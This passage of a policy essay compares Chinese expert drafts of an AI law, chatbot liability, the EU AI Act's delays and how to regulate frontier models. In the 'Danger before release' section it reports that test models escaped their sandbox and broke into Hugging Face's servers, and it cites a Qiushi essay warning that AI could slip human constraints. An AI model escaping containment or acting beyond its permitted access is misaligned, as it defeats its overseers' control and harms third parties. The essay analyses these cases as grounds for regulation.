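Supporters of a comprehensive law have other motives too. Zhao and Zhou Ruijue complain that legal research on AI focuses on risk prevention by default, when the first aim of a law should be innovation. Sun Xiaoxia wants China to put the application of AI first and let its uses drive the industry's development. Zhou Hui gives safety more weight, and China Daily reports that he called a sound legal framework a "safety valve" for AI's healthy development. Tactics probably matter as well, because people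 who fear that a law would slow China down are more likely to accept one that promises computing power and legal relief.

But the relief would disadvantage authors, who would lose payment for some uses of their work, and some injured people, who would find it harder to claim against the company that built a model. Both drafts are also stricter than their first chapters suggest. In serious cases the scholars' draft allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (roughly $7 million) or five per cent of the previous year's turnover, and the Model Law allows up to 50 million yuan or four per cent. The generative AI measures have no fines of their own.

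### A law to show other countries

Zhang's 2024 article describes AI as a key area of international competition over technology and rules. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei likewise want legislation to increase China's influence on global governance. A foreign government can translate and adapt one statute more easily than a collection of departmental rules and technical standards that depend on China's system for controlling online content.

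The advocates are right by definition that no narrower amendment could supply a single text of this kind, but China may not need one. In May 2026 Zhang herself presented the piecemeal approach to the world as an alternative, writing that effective governance may depend "less on a unified grand design" than on responding to risks as they emerge. That November, the Standing Committee ratified the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization when China had no AI law in place.

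Some of the drafts' provisions would also have little appeal in other countries. Both drafts cover activity abroad that affects China, and both provide for retaliation against countries that discriminate against it in AI. Under the Model Law, only a company established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge could get a permit for anything on the negative list. International influence seems more like a possible side benefit of a comprehensive law than a reason to pass one.

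### Two expert drafts

Expert drafts only sometimes influence official bills. In the forum, Webster cites China's privacy law as a discouraging precedent. A government office asked a team at the Academy to work on the law, and the team finished a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and the law that took effect in 2021 kept little of the draft's text.

The table compares the first version of the Model Law with the scholars' draft.

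| | Model Law 1.0 (August 2023) | Scholars' draft (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new National AI Office, with other departments cooperating | Existing departments, each in its own field, under a national coordination mechanism |
| Licensing | A permit before developing or providing anything on the negative list; filing for providers of everything else | No general permit; licences where other laws or administrative regulations require them; registration of critical AI |
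| Liability | Developers and providers that breach their duties and harm someone must pay unless they prove they were not at fault | Providers pay if they breach their duties; for critical AI, they must prove they were not at fault |
| Training data | Public databases and data sharing; no copyright exception | Free use of copyrighted data for a different purpose, if it does not unreasonably harm the owner; developers must name the source |
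| Support | Public computing power, investment funds, trials and purchasing by government bodies | Public computing power, open data, research funding, tax credits, insurance, purchasing preferences |

The biggest difference is over licensing. The Model Law would require a company to get permission before it began developing a product on the negative list. The office would normally have 45 days to decide and could extend that by ten. The scholars' draft has no such requirement. Regulators would instead identify critical AI, and its providers would then have seven working days to register.

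*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), which appeared in April 2024, kept the negative list but eased the rules for providers outside it. According to Zhou Hui's account in the journal discussion, these providers would have to file only once they reached a certain number of users, and those who only did research would not have to file at all. He also proposed tax credits for spending on safety, special zones where cities would have more freedom to govern AI, and both fair use and compulsory licences for training data.

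The June 2025 version, Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, added more help for small firms and a "safe harbour" that limits the liability of generative AI providers. It also added protection for whistleblowers and rights for users, so the changes did not all favour companies. Fair use is still under discussion, and MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* covers an updated academic draft that would clarify how it applies to training open-source foundation models.

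### When a chatbot gives a false answer

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can safely take with his other medicine. The answer is wrong, he follows it, and he ends up in hospital.

Under the Civil Code, a person who says a chatbot's answer injured him would normally have to prove that the company was at fault and that the answer caused the injury. Courts presume fault only where a statute requires it, so the internet regulator cannot reverse the burden of proof in its own rules. The 2023 measures require providers to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable, and a judge can take that duty into account. But the company holds most of the evidence, such as its test results and records of earlier errors.

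He might try product liability instead, which does not require fault. But in a case that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated a chatbot as a service and not a product, and applied the ordinary fault rule. The chatbot had given a user false information about a university and then promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court found that the company had taken reasonable care and was not bound by the chatbot's promise. Other courts need not follow this ruling, and the man in hospital has a much more serious injury, but under the same approach he would still have to prove fault.

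Under the scholars' draft, his position would depend on whether the chatbot counted as critical AI. A leading chatbot might count because of the size and use of its underlying model, or because it significantly affects people's lives. He could check, because regulators would publish their decisions. If it did count, the company would have to prove it was not at fault, probably with the yearly risk assessments and logs that the draft requires. If the company had known of a serious danger and done nothing, he might also get punitive damages.

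If he sued a small company whose chatbot did not count as critical, he would have to show that the company had breached a duty in the draft. The draft requires providers to take measures to prevent false and harmful output and to tell users about a product's limits. If the company had done both and the chatbot still gave a wrong answer, he would probably lose. If the company had built the chatbot on someone else's model, the model's supplier would share liability only if the model was not open-source and the supplier knew or should have known about illegal activity and failed to act. The draft also excludes "free and open-source AI" from its scope, so he might still have to rely on the Civil Code.

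The main gain from his proposal would therefore be the reversed burden of proof against large providers. The Personal Information Protection Law already reverses the burden for people harmed by the mishandling of their data, and does so in a single article. The legislature could add a similar article on chatbots to the Civil Code. It would still have to decide which chatbots the article covered, and whether a company that had tested its model properly should pay for the errors that remained.

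## The EU AI Act, risk classification and frontier risk

Any law that puts heavier duties on some AI systems than on others needs a way to decide which systems get the heavier duties. The best-known method is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which Chinese supporters and opponents of a comprehensive law both criticise.

### The EU Act in late 2026

The EU Act sorts AI systems into four levels, mainly by use. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or score exams, must meet strict requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Some other systems, including chatbots, mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI, and most systems face no requirements. General-purpose models have a separate chapter,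 because one model can serve many uses. Their providers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

Most of the bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, but they depend on technical standards that give companies a recognised way to show compliance, and those standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026.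 The EU therefore amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Omnibus also added the ninth ban, on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

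### What Chinese participants take from it

Zhou Guangquan is a vice-chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee and dean of Tsinghua University's law school. He told a Beijing forum in 2025 that China needed to regulate AI but had no urgent need for a comprehensive law. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reported that he was also reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach. His view matters because his committee reviews bills before the Standing Committee votes on them. He spoke more than a year before the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, so the postponement cannot explain his reluctance.

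In a May 2026 Fudan University interview, the Shanghai governance researcher Yao Xu calls the EU AI Act a cautionary example. He says the EU legislated fairly quickly but still has many problems applying the rules in high-risk areas, and will find it extremely difficult to adjust them later. He nevertheless thinks the Act's risk tiers are "worth trying", and would try them within China's existing rules.

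Yao also draws a lesson from the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Many countries modelled their own laws on it, which often took three or four years. By the time those laws took effect, the EU had begun to doubt its original rules, and the other countries had little room to adjust. This is a good argument against copying the EU, but a weaker one against a law that China designs for itself. Yao also thinks the EU relies so much on detailed law because it needs clear, uniform rules to hold its member states together. China's central government has other ways of directing its provinces, so this too is mainly an argument against copying the EU.

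Some critics of the Act still want China to have its own AI law. Wang Yi notes the complaint that the EU's strict tiers make it harder for small firms to innovate, yet she proposes a dedicated law with graded duties. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei recommend clear safety limits but would adjust regulation to the context, to keep security concerns from spreading to everything. Yao's position shows that someone can also approve of the EU's tiers without wanting an AI law.

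### Whether the delay counts against a comprehensive law

The high-risk duties ran into trouble mainly because the Act set their start date before anyone had written the standards for meeting them. A narrow rule can have the same problem. China's generative AI measures were in force for about six months before companies had a pass mark for the safety assessment.

The EU's delay is much longer, though, and the Act's breadth probably contributed to it. The standards bodies had to work on requirements for recruitment software, exam scoring, credit checks and much else at the same time. A Chinese law that put detailed duties on every high-risk use from a single date would risk the same kind of delay. Dai Xin's thin law would largely avoid this by leaving most of the detailed duties to other rules. Lawmakers could also have each duty take effect only once its standard is ready. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*,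 a report for Fudan University by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), mentions that the Commission proposed something like this in November 2025. The final Omnibus, however, went back to fixed dates.

Yao's prediction that the EU would find adjustment extremely difficult looks only half right. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is quick for a union of 27 countries. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She had already criticised the Act for over-regulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and thinks the EU has only gained time. If she is right, legislators found it much easier to postpone the Act's deadlines than to reconsider its duties. That could happen with any large statute, so it is a fair argument for China to wait. The EU's other difficulties are mostly arguments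 against the design of its Act, rather than against comprehensive laws in general.

### The Zhejiang University draft

On 24 September 2026 a team at Zhejiang University published an expert draft with a different way of classifying AI. Red Star News (红星新闻) reports that the team cut its text from 174 articles to 99 over nearly half a year and visited more than 20 companies. According to Caixin, the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

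The Zhejiang draft grades three things separately. The theory behind it comes from Sun Xiaoxia, who directs the university's institute for digital law. In his June 2026 essay, he argues that the EU Act classifies AI by field of use and effects on people's rights, and pays too little attention to what a system can do and how well it judges. He expects this to overregulate immature systems and underregulate highly autonomous ones.

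| Scale | What assessors would consider | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to act (能) | Autonomy, reach of its decisions, access to tools, ability to run continuously and to change its digital or physical surroundings | Assisted processing; limited automation; high automation; autonomous execution |
| Cognitive reliability (智) | Accuracy and consistency, calibrated confidence, robustness, handling of unusual inputs, explainability, security, human takeover, limits on behaviour, traceability | Basic; moderate; higher; highly controlled |
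| Impact of the task (事) | Interests at stake; likelihood, severity and reversibility of harm; number and vulnerability of the people affected; available remedies | Low; moderate; high |

Sun holds that risk comes from a mismatch between the three, not from a machine's strength. If a system can act continuously but can't reliably notice when something is wrong, that matters little in a game but a great deal in a task that affects people's physical safety. The draft presumes a high impact for tasks that involve areas such as life and health, personal liberty, education, employment, justice or public safety. It also bans some uses whatever their level.

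Sun gives the example of medical imaging. He says AI can analyse large numbers of scans quickly, but its reasoning is limited in difficult cases, so a hospital that handed those cases over to it completely would create a mismatch.

Suppose a hospital uses a system to mark suspicious spots on routine chest scans, and a doctor checks every scan. The system only assists, so its capability to act is at the lowest level, but the task's impact is high because it concerns health. If tests on routine scans put the system's reliability at the third of the four levels, the combination seems acceptable.

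The hospital then lets the same system diagnose rare diseases and send the results to patients without a doctor's approval. The impact is still high, but the capability to act has risen to the third or fourth level. Reliability has probably fallen, because the system was trained on few such cases and may not recognise that a scan is unusual. Sun would want the hospital to keep the system. It could require a doctor's approval again or return the system to simpler scans.

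The example also exposes a weakness. Sun says people should assign tasks to AI according to their difficulty, but the draft's third scale measures impact, and both the routine scan and the rare disease count as high. Only the reliability score, which assessors would give for a particular use, can reflect the difference in difficulty.

Under the EU Act this system would probably be high-risk in both situations, so the Zhejiang scheme makes a useful distinction that the EU's label does not. But the two schemes are closer than Sun suggests. The EU requires accuracy, robustness and human oversight from all high-risk systems, which covers much of his second scale. In his complaint about capability, Sun also overlooks the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which the European Parliament says regulates them according to their capabilities.

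Sun told Red Star News that the questions most in need of further work are how to test cognitive reliability, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how assessment results fit with existing liability rules.

The first is the hardest because the reliability score combines at least nine properties, and it is unclear how an assessor should rank a system that is very accurate but cannot explain its answers. Sun admits that the standard for judgement is vague and relative. He proposes to measure judgement through observable abilities, such as reasoning, explanation, applying knowledge in a new field and self-correction. This is sensible, but it blurs the line between his first two scales, because some capabilities then serve as evidence of judgement.

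As for the second, the three scales produce 48 combinations, and somebody has to decide which are acceptable. If the law leaves that to regulators, companies will face the same uncertainty as under the earlier expert drafts.

The man whom a chatbot misled about painkillers could lose his liability claim if a court accepted a good assessment as proof that the company took reasonable care. But if the court gave the assessment no weight, companies would have less reason to take assessments seriously.

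Under the draft, assessors would also judge a specific version of a system in a specific use and environment, and reassess it when the system or the task changes. This follows from the theory, but AI companies update their models often, and repeated assessments could reduce the relief the draft offers small firms.

### The most capable models in the expert drafts

Frontier risk, the danger of severe harm from the most capable models, is hard to classify by use. One customer may use a model to write advertisements while another uses it to search for software vulnerabilities, and the developer may not know in advance everything the model can do.

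The scholars' draft of March 2024 treats large foundation models as "critical AI". Besides the yearly risk assessment, Zhang and colleagues would require the models' developers and providers to set up a dedicated safety department, name a person in charge and keep an emergency plan. In an incident, they would have to activate the plan and report to the regulator, and they could interrupt the system's operation if necessary. Regulators would run random tests, commission outside audits when needed and organise emergency drills for providers.

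Some of these substantial duties apply to developers as well as to companies that offer a service. For example, developers would have to plan and build safety measures together with the model. But scale of use is one of the draft's tests for a large foundation model, and a model still in training has no users. If a model has to meet every test, it would fall outside this part of the definition until after its release. The general duty to assess safety risks also applies before a company provides a product, and by then the company could have been using the model internally for a long time. The eight articles on critical AI do not mention loss of control or set a test for dangerous abilities.

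Under the Model Law, regulators could intervene earlier, because developing anything on the negative list would require a permit. They could put the most powerful models on that list but would not have to. Because of version 2.0's exemption for research, the developer of an unlisted frontier model would have no filing duty during the model's research phase.

The Zhejiang draft covers research, testing, deployment, operation, updates and retirement. Its theory can also account for some frontier risk, since Sun considers a system especially dangerous when its ability to act exceeds its judgement. It is less clear how to grade a model that departs from its task, because the third scale starts from a task that people give the system, and Sun says that AI may turn an old task into a new one.

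### What jurists say about loss of control

The jurists who lead the debate over a national law have written much more about copyright, liability and the division of powers than about loss of control. In 2024, Wang Hongyu warned against exaggerating AI's risks, which was typical of the official caution at the time.

Sun addresses the subject directly, but mainly to reassure people. He thinks much of the fear comes from a mistake about probability. People imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks, unclear responsibility and superintelligence all arriving together, when several risks are usually far less likely to occur at once than any one of them is to occur. He is right about the arithmetic. If five independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance, all five would occur in only one in 100,000 cases. But at least one would occur in about 41 per cent of cases, and a legislature has to worry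 about that possibility too. A severe loss of control would also be a disaster even if none of the other four happened.

Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, takes superintelligence more seriously as a legal problem. In a remark that Yang and colleagues cite, Zhang asks how the law should divide liability when several actors cause harm together, and how to build a system for preventing risk. Liability rules can encourage companies to be careful, but they work poorly for harm so great that no company could pay for it.

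Yang and colleagues, who write mainly as ethicists, go further and doubt that risk tiers can work for superintelligence. Tiers require officials to identify a danger and estimate its size beforehand, and they argue that neither would be possible with a system that keeps improving itself and changes the people who use it. They propose a kind of ethical contract between humans and machines, with conflicts suspended until people have discussed them. This would be hard to write into a statute, and their criticism applies to narrow rules as much as to a comprehensive law.

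### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, put the danger in much stronger terms. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published under the byline Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article says that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also thinks that traditional assessments can hardly predict the limits of advanced autonomous agents.

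This is very different from telling lawmakers not to exaggerate. Because the essay appeared in the Party's own journal, Chinese jurists who want rules on loss of control should find it easier to raise the subject. But the essay is about international governance and does not mention a national AI law. Qing Yuan argues that no country can manage these risks alone, and complains that global governance is slow, fragmented and weakly enforced. Supporters of a comprehensive law also call China's domestic rules fragmented, but the essay does not draw that parallel. Qing Yuan calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, while leaving industry room to experiment, which both supporters and opponents of a comprehensive law could accept.

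### Danger before release

An accident in July 2026 showed that a model can do harm before its public release. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, recounts what OpenAI disclosed. The company was testing how well two models, one of them a more powerful unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws. Researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to measure their full ability, but had not given them direct internet access. The models exploited a flaw to escape the test environment, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and broke into its servers.

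Zhong takes the accident as evidence that the United States pays too little attention to safety. China's own rules would be poorly suited to the same accident in a Chinese laboratory. The generative AI measures would not cover an unreleased model, and companies file a model before deployment, not before training or testing. Rules for cars or companion apps would not apply. The ethics review rules of March 2026 do cover research and development, but an ethics committee may not be able to judge whether a test environment is secure. The police could investigate the break-in afterwards, but they would probably struggle to bring a hacking charge if the staff had not known what the models were doing, because the charge requires intent.

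The EU Act has a similar weakness. Article 1, in Ding Xiaodong's Chinese translation, describes the chapter on general-purpose models as rules for placing them on the market. A model that a company keeps only for its own staff could therefore fall outside the chapter.

Rules for particular sectors cannot deal with this danger well, because a model in training does not yet belong to a sector. A targeted rule could, if it applied to the model itself, for instance to any training run above a certain amount of computing power. It could require secure test environments, checks before internal use and prompt reports of accidents. The government's plan for safety standards throughout the life cycle of AI systems might supply some of the technical detail.

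Such a rule would need more legal authority if it let officials refuse permission. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry or agency cannot create a new licence through its own rules, so a permit for large training runs would need a statute or a State Council decision or regulation. Frontier risk is therefore a good reason to regulate at a level above departmental rules, but China could address it without a comprehensive law.

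Regulators would also need to know that a training run was taking place. Under the scholars' draft, a provider would register only after regulators had identified its model as critical AI, so registration would not alert them to models they didn't know about. The Model Law would require the company to approach regulators first, by applying for a permit, but only for models already on the negative list.
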